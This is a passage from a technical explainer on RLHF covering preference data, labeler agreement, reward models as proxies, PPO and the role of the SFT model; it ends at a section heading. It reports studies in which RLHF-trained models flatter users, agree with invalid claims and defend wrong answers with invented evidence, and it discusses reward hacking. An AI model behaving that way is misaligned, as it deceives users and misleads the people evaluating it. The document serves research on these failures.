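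For Llama 2, Meta chose to collect one pair of answers per prompt because this allowed more varied prompts for the same effort. Labelers wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/ unsure". They judged helpfulness and safety separately, since a clear guide to making a bomb would be helpful but unsafe. Meta gathered more than 1.4 million comparisons.

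The choice of scale affects the data too. Some interfaces let labelers declare a tie, while others, such as the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, force a choice. Lambert notes that developers often reduce graded ratings to a simple preference before training. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

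### How often labelers agree

The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed on 77.3%. The screening therefore didn't produce a group that agreed more often than the vendors' ordinary workers, though both groups may differ from the people who use the model.

Two labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, so 72.6% agreement is less impressive than it looks. If p is the share of labelers who prefer the more popular answer, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement would be 72.6% if every pair of answers divided labelers 84 to 16. Real data mix easier and harder pairs, and Meta found that labelers agreed more when the answers were more distinct.

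Researchers sometimes measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers judged 200 pairs of answers and agreed on 78.0%, with a kappa of 0.527.

Labelers agree more when the questions are more specific. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback*, people marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information, and they agreed more on each of these than on which answer was better overall. An overall comparison leaves each labeler to decide how much an error matters relative to an omission. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however, because two labelers can miss the same mistake.

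### Whether judging is easier than writing

Developers collect comparisons largely because they believe that people judge answers better than they write them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, state a version of this as an assumption: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. By "easier" they mean that it takes less labour or effort, or fewer insights. The argument that comparisons can make a model better than its demonstrators needs four premises:

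1. Judging an answer is easier than writing one of the same quality.
2. The model sometimes produces better answers than the labelers would write.
3. Labelers usually recognise those answers as better.
4. Training on the judgments makes such answers more common.

The claim about effort is well supported. In the robot and Atari experiments, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and they could recognise a backflip without knowing how to control the robot's joints. Liu and colleagues make the same point about text, where qualities such as tone and creativity are hard to capture in one ideal answer. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging the answer is as hard as giving it. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation usually takes less work than finding one.

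Meta's team examined 180 examples and was surprised that the SFT model's answers were often as good as those written by people. It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and put more effort into comparisons. The Llama 2 paper also makes a stronger conjecture, quoted by Rickard in *The RLHF Advantage*, that RLHF is the fundamental reason models surpass human annotators at some writing tasks, but a check of 180 examples can't establish this.

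In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic compared its models' answers with those of professional writers. Its reward model scored the models' answers higher. But Anthropic had trained the models to score highly on that same reward model, and it warns that this may largely explain the result.

The third premise is the argument's weakest, because a judgment can be easy to make and still be wrong. How often that happens depends on the kind of answer.

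If a labeler compares C, which never answers the child, with D, which gives a false explanation, either choice raises the score of one bad answer relative to another. Such pairs are common in safety data. In 35% of Llama 2's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe. In 47% both were safe, and in 18% only the preferred answer was safe. The model can still learn from two bad answers which one is less harmful, but a demonstration would be more useful because the comparison contains no example of a good answer.

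Checking each step of a proof is usually easier than discovering it, which is consistent with Leike and colleagues' assumption. But a single false step can invalidate a proof, and a labeler in a hurry will not check them all. If one step in a 40-step proof is wrong and the labeler checks ten at random, the chance of finding the error is 25%. The labeler may then prefer a neat, invalid proof to a clumsy, valid one. Leike and colleagues propose training other models to help people with evaluations that are too complex for them, which in effect accepts that the assumption fails for unaided labelers on some tasks.

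A labeler can miss a subtle factual error. Suppose a version of answer A says that air scatters red light more than blue. It reads just as well as the original, and a labeler who doesn't know the physics has no reason to reject it. Anthropic's paper includes an answer with mistakes that it describes as hard for most readers to notice without reference material. Looking up every claim would help, but the labeler would then have to do much of the research that a careful writer does.

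There may be no right answer about which of two poems is more moving. A labeler's choice is reliable evidence of that labeler's taste, but other readers may disagree. Some judgments may not even express a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions of value. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent labelers therefore don't simply cancel each other out, though consistency alone can't prove that the remaining judgments are sincere.

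The claim that judging a response is easier than writing one is most convincing when the labeler can assess quality just by reading the response, as with clarity or following an instruction. It is least convincing when quality depends on facts or reasoning that the labeler hasn't checked.

### What labelers reward by mistake

Labelers' random mistakes make the reward model's scores less precise, but a large enough dataset averages them out. If labelers share a mistake, the reward model learns it no matter how large the dataset is.

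Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people tend to prefer longer answers, including a positive correlation between length and preference in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. In research from 2020, adjusting for length reduced the measured improvement in human preference. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them isn't necessarily a mistake.

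Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate style from content. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as length, structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. In these controlled pairs, the features had a slight negative correlation with human preference, averaging −0.12. People slightly preferred answers without the added length, jargon or vagueness.

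The team then examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset widely used to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Much of the apparent taste for long or technical answers may therefore come from other qualities that go with them. In the controlled pairs, reward models trained on the full dataset favoured the exaggerated features, with an average correlation of +0.36. A pattern in the data can therefore mislead a reward model even if labelers had good reasons for their choices. Structure was an exception because people and reward models both tended to prefer it.

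The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate. The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which people judged answers and programs from a model before and after RLHF. Most of the people judging programs were students who knew Python. According to the summary in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the model defended wrong answers with more convincing evidence after training, some of it invented or selective. People approved its outputs more often, although correctness barely changed. Critics later reported bugs in the training setup, which weaken the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The experiment also does not show whether the tone or the invented evidence persuaded people.

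Agreement with the user has received the most attention. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an influential 2023 analysis that found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. Many writers have since blamed human feedback for sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to flatter users and endorse their mistakes.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested that explanation at Meta by asking whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the claim was valid. On a test of 299 items, it matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

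| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns claims that were true. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, people likewise chose the more sycophantic version only about half the time. The results from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, are more worrying because the preference for agreement was strongest when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a preference for agreeing with true claims carries a risk, because a model may learn from it that agreement is good in general.

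*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines the bias as a preference for whichever view the user has signalled. It can therefore appear in prompts from both sides of a debate, so balancing the opinions in a dataset would not necessarily reduce it. The paper conjectures that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's results would fit that conjecture, but its users, prompts and instructions differ too much from those of the other datasets for the comparison to test it. Having someone else judge the answers would also be awkward in a long conversation, as Lambert notes, because that person would have to choose an answer before the user could write the next message.

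## The reward model as a proxy for human preference

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the policy writes during training, and developers use a reward model to supply these scores because labelers would take too long. Labelers can't judge the answers in advance, because the policy hasn't written them yet, and each update to the policy has to wait for its scores. If InstructGPT's policy had written eight answers to each of its 31,144 prompts and a labeler had taken a minute to judge each answer, a single pass through the prompts would have taken about 4,150 hours, or two years of full-time work.

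### From the SFT model to a single score

A language model converts the text it has read into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its last layer, the unembedding layer, turns that vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed this layer and trained the network to output one number instead. Liu and colleagues write the simplest replacement as a weighted sum:

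r(x, y) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the numbers in the vector for prompt x and answer y, and w₁ to w_d are weights that the reward model learns. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, d is 4,096. The sample code in Lambert's RLHF Book uses the vector at the answer's last token, by which point the network has processed the whole answer. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network along with the new weights.

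Much of a reward model's ability comes from the model it is trained from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than reward models ten times larger built on Llama. The reward model can also be much smaller than the policy. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training larger ones could be unstable.

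For each pair of answers, the training program computes a loss from the scores of the preferred answer, y₁, and the rejected one, y₂:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the labeler's choice. In the invented example, answer A, the clear explanation, has a score of 2, and B, the textbook one, has a score of 0. If a labeler chose A, the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, it would be 2.13. The loss is also steeper when the order is wrong (a slope of 0.88 against 0.12, ignoring sign), so training changes the scores most where they contradict the labelers.

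For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before computing the loss, basing the margin on labelers' ratings of how much better their choice was. With a margin of 1, the loss for A over B would be 0.31 instead of 0.13, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. According to the RLHF Book, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. Developers usually train reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting, but Malik and colleagues trained eight of their 18 best reward models for two.

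OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero, which meant that any answer with a positive score had scored above the average demonstration. The shift didn't change the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. It also didn't affect which policy was best, because every policy's average reward changed by the same amount. Multiplying the scores by a number greater than one, however, would make the predicted preferences stronger and give the reward more weight against the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. For example, doubling A's lead over B from 2 to 4 would raise the predicted chance of choosing A from 88% to 98%.

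### The steps from users' interests to a score

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish the ground truth reward, which measures what the developer wants from an answer but which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. Developers train the language model to raise the average proxy reward, hoping that the average ground truth reward will rise too.

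The reward model's score would still be a proxy even if it ranked every known answer correctly, because training would optimise the score and not the ground truth reward. Training treats two answers with the same score alike, even if one is true and the other false.

The ground truth reward is an idealisation, because it assumes that one function can describe what everyone wants. Ouyang and colleagues' account of whose preferences InstructGPT learned shows that several different quantities lie behind the score:

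1. what is good for the people an answer affects
2. what users want
3. what labelers judge to be best under written instructions
4. the choices in the dataset
5. the scores fitted to those choices
6. the scores of answers unlike those in the dataset

Users can want things that are bad for them. A child might enjoy the flattery in answer D but be worse off for believing that the sky reflects the oceans. OpenAI's customers were often businesses with their own users, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that started with its employees, so even the prompts came from an unrepresentative group.

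Labelers had to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone, without knowing where the answer would appear or who would read it. A labeler who sees only "Why is the sky blue?" can't tell that a ten-year-old is asking, and might reasonably choose B.

Labelers also followed OpenAI's instructions, which changed during the project. When they judged answers for the training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what it really cared about. The reward model therefore learned a different standard from the one OpenAI used to evaluate the result. OpenAI explains that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse, and that it left those decisions for later.

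The instructions may have affected the model's style too. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The researchers also chose labelers partly by how well the labelers' rankings agreed with their own, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They say they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labelers and themselves.

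Recording a judgment as a choice discards the reasons for it. If a labeler rejects D, the dataset doesn't show whether the problem was the false physics, the flattery or the length. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data don't show whether everyone would make the same choice or people would be evenly divided. Following the majority's choice can also be unfair. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the judgments of labelers from a minority group might deserve more weight when a text mainly affects that group.

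Fitting the scores introduces further errors, such as the bias towards exaggerated style that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models. These errors can grow when the policy writes answers unlike those in the dataset. Razin and colleagues trained a reward model on answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. It ordered 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. When they trained a reward model entirely on the policy's own answers, it ordered 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. The drop in accuracy outside the training data would probably be larger for an answer as rare as D, but the network still gives it a score. If the better answers to other prompts were often long and contained praise, that score might be 3, which is higher than A's.

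### How well the score predicts labelers' choices

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned only their own labelers' tastes. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by labelers in the excluded group.

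The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labelers shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the experiment couldn't detect a mistake they all made. It also tested only the step from recorded choices to fitted scores.

Pairs of labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model that is right 72.4% of the time predicts a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would. This doesn't mean that it is as good as possible. The best a model can do is to pick the answer that most labelers prefer, and the accuracy this would give depends on how the disagreements are distributed. Consider two extreme cases, both consistent with 72.6% agreement:

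| How labelers divide | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 84 to 16 on every pair | 84% |
| Unanimous on 45% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 73% |

InstructGPT's reward model would be more than 11 percentage points short in the first case and almost perfect in the second. The agreement rate alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a reward model scores rare answers. Suppose the invented reward model orders A, B and C correctly but wrongly places D above all of them. If a tester samples pairs from the SFT model in which the two answers are of different kinds, the reward model will rank 99.6% of the pairs correctly. Its only errors involve D, which almost never appears in the sample. But training would make D more probable if the policy produced it often enough.

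### Benchmark scores and the results of training

RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them real user questions that had not appeared in earlier tests. In most of its six categories, the reward model must score the one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One category covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly favouring one correct answer over another.

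Malik and colleagues tested correctness instead of agreement with people's preferences, which they consider too subjective. Their benchmark therefore compares reward model scores with a more direct, though imperfect, standard than labelers' judgments. For factual accuracy, for instance, they kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate.

The team first tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is by using 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. A model writes several answers (16 in this case) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills.

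Malik and colleagues got a different result with reinforcement learning. They used 17 reward models to train copies of the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 across nine tests before this training. A version trained on the same preference data by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave worse results. But among those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, a higher score made little difference, and all of them brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version.

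Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They had started from a different model than the policy had, such as Meta's instruction-tuned Llama when the policy was a Tülu SFT model. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the reinforcement learning prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy rather than download the finished model.

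Razin and colleagues offer a reason accuracy might matter less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N sampling. Picking the best of 16 answers depends only on how their scores are ordered. In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores also matter, because the policy learns from how far each answer's score is above or below the average. If all the answers the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, it has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

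The invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the correct order is A, B, C, D, and consider two new reward models, both with scores between −1 and 1:

| Answer | Probability under the SFT model | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.699 | 0.01 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | −1 | 0.5 |

The first reward model orders all six pairs correctly, while the second gets three wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the initial push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by the amount by which its score exceeds the average. For A, this is 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.01), or 0.002, with the first reward model, and 0.2 × (1 + 0.15), or 0.23, with the second. The less accurate reward model therefore pushes the policy towards the best answer more than 100 times as strongly. It also pushes the policy towards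 C and D, so its errors would matter more as training continued.

Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the scores across the policy's own answers. They prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement, which is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes the bound ten times larger. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact calculations, whereas real training relies on samples.

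The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. An existing reward model served as the ground truth because having people judge every answer would have been expensive. The experiments compared five ordinary reward models with one that had perfect accuracy but compressed scores. The perfectly accurate model had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary ones, and it improved the policy much more slowly. Even the simulated ground truth, with a variance of 0.26, was at first a worse training signal than one of its imperfect proxies. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the ground truth reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell.

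After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in the ground truth reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the experiment included a reward model designed to be accurate but ineffective. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the ground truth reward.

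The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well but barely separate another's. This might help explain why Malik and colleagues' best reward models failed with an unrelated policy, but they didn't test that explanation. Both papers imply that developers should test a reward model on answers from the policy they intend to train.

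### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers can also produce a reward without fitting a network to people's comparisons. They can ask a language model to judge the answers, give that judge a list of criteria (a rubric), or check the answers automatically. Each method avoids some of the errors that can make the score diverge from users' interests.

A model judge reads instructions, the prompt and the answers, then writes a verdict or a grade, so developers don't need to collect comparisons and train a new network on them. But the instructions can differ from what users want, and Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, warn that the judge has its own biases. Since developers usually train such models on human preferences too, some of the judge's errors may come from that earlier training.

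Language models used as judges aren't always more accurate than reward models. On RewardBench 2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model from 2025, averaged 79.5, while the best conventional reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1. Gemini was much better on maths (89.8 against 77.6) but worse on safety (88.1 against 96.7). Newer models may judge better, but the result shows that a small network trained for the task could compete with a far larger one.

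A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, which makes the standard easier to inspect and change than a set of learned weights. For the child's question, it might require correct physics, words a ten-year-old knows, and no flattery. A judge then scores each answer against the list. The rubric's author can still leave something out, and the judge can misread an answer.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested rubrics on short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reward rose steadily until it was close to the maximum. Its stories improved early on but showed no consistent improvement after that, when a stronger model compared them with the original model's.

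The team then changed how the judge used the rubric. A frozen copy of the original model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward on that criterion was the share of comparisons it won. A story that beat five of seven others, for example, got a reward of 0.71. Every 100 training steps, the program added a criterion and gave it half the total weight, and the older ones shared the other half. On one fiction benchmark, the resulting model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for the model trained with the fixed rubric. In 70.5% of cases, people preferred its stories to the original model's. The method needed no human comparisons for training, but people still had to decide what counts as good fiction and write the criteria.

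Dou and colleagues trained a reward model, called POLAR, that gives a higher score in reinforcement learning to an answer that resembles a good reference answer, written by a person or a strong model. They first trained it to recognise whether two answers came from the same language model, then fine-tuned it on people's rankings. A 7-billion-parameter version predicted preferences between creative-writing answers 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for leading conventional reward models. The method brings a kind of demonstration back into the reward, but it requires a reference for each prompt and could give too low a score to an answer that is good in a different way from the reference.

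Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. These checks don't need a labeler to judge the answer or a network to generalise from earlier choices. Developers still have to make sure that a check measures what they intend, because code can pass its tests and be badly written, and a correct result can follow from faulty reasoning. Programs also don't reliably extract the final answer from the text, so Malik and colleagues checked all their maths examples by hand.

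According to the RLHF Book, developers label complete solutions as correct or incorrect, then train an outcome reward model to predict at each token whether the solution will turn out to be correct. A process reward model is trained on labels for each reasoning step and scores the steps separately. Both models are trained to predict correctness rather than general preference, but their scores can still be wrong on unfamiliar answers.

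| Reward | Source of the standard | Main remaining sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to comparisons | labelers' choices | all the steps described above |
| Model judge | instructions and the judge's own training | unsuitable instructions, the judge's biases |
| Rubric with a judge | written criteria | missing criteria, misjudged answers |
| POLAR | reference answers and people's rankings | poor references, good answers that differ from them |
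| Outcome reward model | labels for correct solutions | fitting errors, unfamiliar answers |
| Automatic check | a rule, known solution or test | faulty checks, qualities that the check doesn't cover |

Verifiable rewards remove the most steps but cover the fewest tasks. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of language model use is open-ended, including creative writing, advice and explanations. Dou and colleagues note that rules for judging such work are complicated and hard to write in advance. If a developer managed to write a reliable check for the physics of the sky, it would reject D, which labelers would almost never have seen. But it would pass both A and B, because the difference between them is whether a ten-year-old can understand the answer.

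## How the reward model guides reinforcement learning, and what the SFT model contributes

A reward model fitted to comparisons can give A and B different scores, and the RL step turns that difference into a difference in probability. In the invented example, the reward model scores A at 2, B at 0 and C at −1. It mistakenly scores D, the flattering and false answer, at 4, because labelers almost never had the chance to reject it.

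### One round of training

The training program picks a prompt, such as the child's question, and the current policy writes an answer. The reward model scores the finished answer. The program then subtracts a penalty that depends on how the answer's probability has changed since SFT:

net score = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the start, the policy is a copy of the SFT model, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero. Suppose training then raises the policy's probability for A from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers its probability for B from 0.699 to 0.4. With β at 1, A's penalty is ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, which leaves a net score of 1.08. B gets a bonus of 0.56, because the logarithm is negative when an answer has become less likely. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the SFT model.

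Finally, the program adjusts the policy to make answers with a high net score more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of only 0.02 for InstructGPT, so the same change would have lowered A's net score by about 0.02 points. Their policy generated 256,000 answers in all, about eight for each prompt, in batches of 512.

### How PPO changes the policy

A score of 2 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another, because comparisons don't fix the level of scores across prompts. PPO therefore trains another network, the critic or value function, to predict the policy's score. InstructGPT's critic started as a copy of the reward model. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted score. The SFT model's average score on the child's question is 0.30, so with a perfect critic the first advantages would be +1.70 for A, −0.30 for B, −1.30 for C and +3.70 for D. B is a correct answer,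 but training makes it less probable because it scores below the average.

The update has to divide the credit for an answer among its tokens. The reward model that Ouyang and colleagues used scored only the finished answer, so the critic had to estimate how much each token contributed to that score. They applied the KL penalty at each token, so when the policy wrote a token that the SFT model would hardly ever have written, the penalty fell on that token.

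PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from one batch. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, a token from a good answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%, say from 0.10 to 0.12. This limit, called clipping, makes sense because the batch came from a slightly older policy, and its scores are a poor guide to a policy that has moved far away. But clipping resets with every batch, so it can't replace the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. A token whose probability rose by 20% in each of 13 batches would end up more than ten times as probable.

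PPO is no longer the only common choice. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the main methods for language models. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same prompt, instead of using a critic. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) treats PPO, GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, as different ways to approximate the same objective, with the SFT model as the reference.

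### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus the weighted KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

The best possible policy has a simple formula. Multiply each answer's probability under the SFT model by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π\*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

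To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [ π\*(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective cancels the SFT model's probabilities and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so J is highest at π\*. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference". He points out that, unlike SFT, the RL step minimises a divergence averaged over the policy's own answers, so the policy can almost stop producing a kind of answer that scores badly.

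With β at 1, the example works out as follows:

| Answer | Probability under the SFT model | Score | exp(score) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear and correct | 0.2 | 2 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.65 |
| B, correct but in textbook language | 0.699 | 0 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.31 |
| C, drifts into another question | 0.1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.02 |
| D, flattering and wrong | 0.001 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.055 | 0.02 |

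B was the most frequent demonstration, but after the RL step, the policy is about twice as likely to produce A as B. The odds of A against B have grown by a factor of 7.4, which is also the Bradley–Terry model's predicted odds that a labeler will prefer A to B. When β is 1, the new policy's odds between any two answers are the SFT model's odds multiplied by the predicted odds of preference, so the demonstrators' habits still affect which answers the policy gives.

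They count because the penalty lowers the net score of a policy that moves away from them. A policy that always wrote A would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39, compared with 0.82 at the optimum. A policy that always wrote D would have a reward of 4 but a penalty of 6.91, for a net score of −2.91. At the optimum, all four answers have the same net score, so every advantage is zero and training leaves the policy unchanged. D is still 24 times as probable there as it was before training, the largest relative increase of the four.

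Nobody can use this formula directly on a real model because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, an exact calculation requires a list of all possible answers. Training has to approach the optimum by sampling and may stop well short of it.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers from the SFT model and needs no further training. The table compares it with the optimum of the RL step, using the same four scores:

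| Answer | SFT model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | RL optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 58.8% | 95.7% | 65% |
| B | 69.9% | 40.7% | 2.8% | 31% |
| C | 10% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.6% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

Sixteen samples are enough that A is usually the result, but the developer has to generate 16 answers to every request for as long as the assistant is in use. RL moves most of that computation into training.

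*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a model's best-of-n results strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that a *reward model's* benchmark score predicted best-of-n results much better than it predicted RL results. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues are concerned with differences between the models that write the answers.

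### The SFT model as a starting point

Reinforcement learning uses the SFT model in three ways. The policy starts as a copy of it, the penalty measures the policy's distance from it, and the reward model was trained on comparisons of its answers. Different networks can fill these roles. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used one version as both the policy's starting point and the penalty's reference. That version had been fine-tuned for only two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in, whereas the SFT model used as a baseline had been trained for 16 epochs.

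The formula for the optimum includes the SFT model as a reference but doesn't specify where training begins. The starting point matters because the policy can learn only from answers it has generated. With unlimited samples and perfect updates, it wouldn't matter. In 16 answers drawn from the SFT model, the chance of getting A at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%. For D, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%. An excellent answer with a probability of 0.001 would be just as hard to find.

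An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times exp(r/β) is zero. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole answer can be astronomically small, which has the same effect in practice.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how the starting model affects reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned some model copies to make a particular film quotation more probable and others to make it almost impossible. They then used reinforcement learning to train all the copies to produce the quotation, with a reward of 1 for an answer that contained it and 0 otherwise, apart from a penalty for length. The first group learned quickly. The second group never produced the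 quotation, so it never received a reward and learned nothing.

Two unmodified models fell in between. Qwen2-7B, which started at a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed. The pair can't locate a threshold because the models differ in size and pretraining, and the smaller one might have succeeded with a longer run or more samples. This makes them weaker evidence than the fine-tuned copies.

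The failures also depended on the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues report that a sufficiently detailed and correct reward can teach a model behaviour that it had almost never produced. For the quotation, they gave more partial credit the fewer letters the model would have to change. A reward model also gives graded scores, so even if the SFT model never wrote A, the reward model might score a slightly plainer version of B above the others, and training could move towards clear language in small steps. This would work only if the reward model ranked the intermediate answers correctly.

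The probabilities a model starts RL with can affect the result even when the reward contains no information. With random scores, the answers a model writes most often also collect the most high scores. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards can improve a model on a narrow set of prompts if it already gives the correct answers a high probability, but that they damage it on a broad set. A higher test score after RL therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward.

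### Coverage

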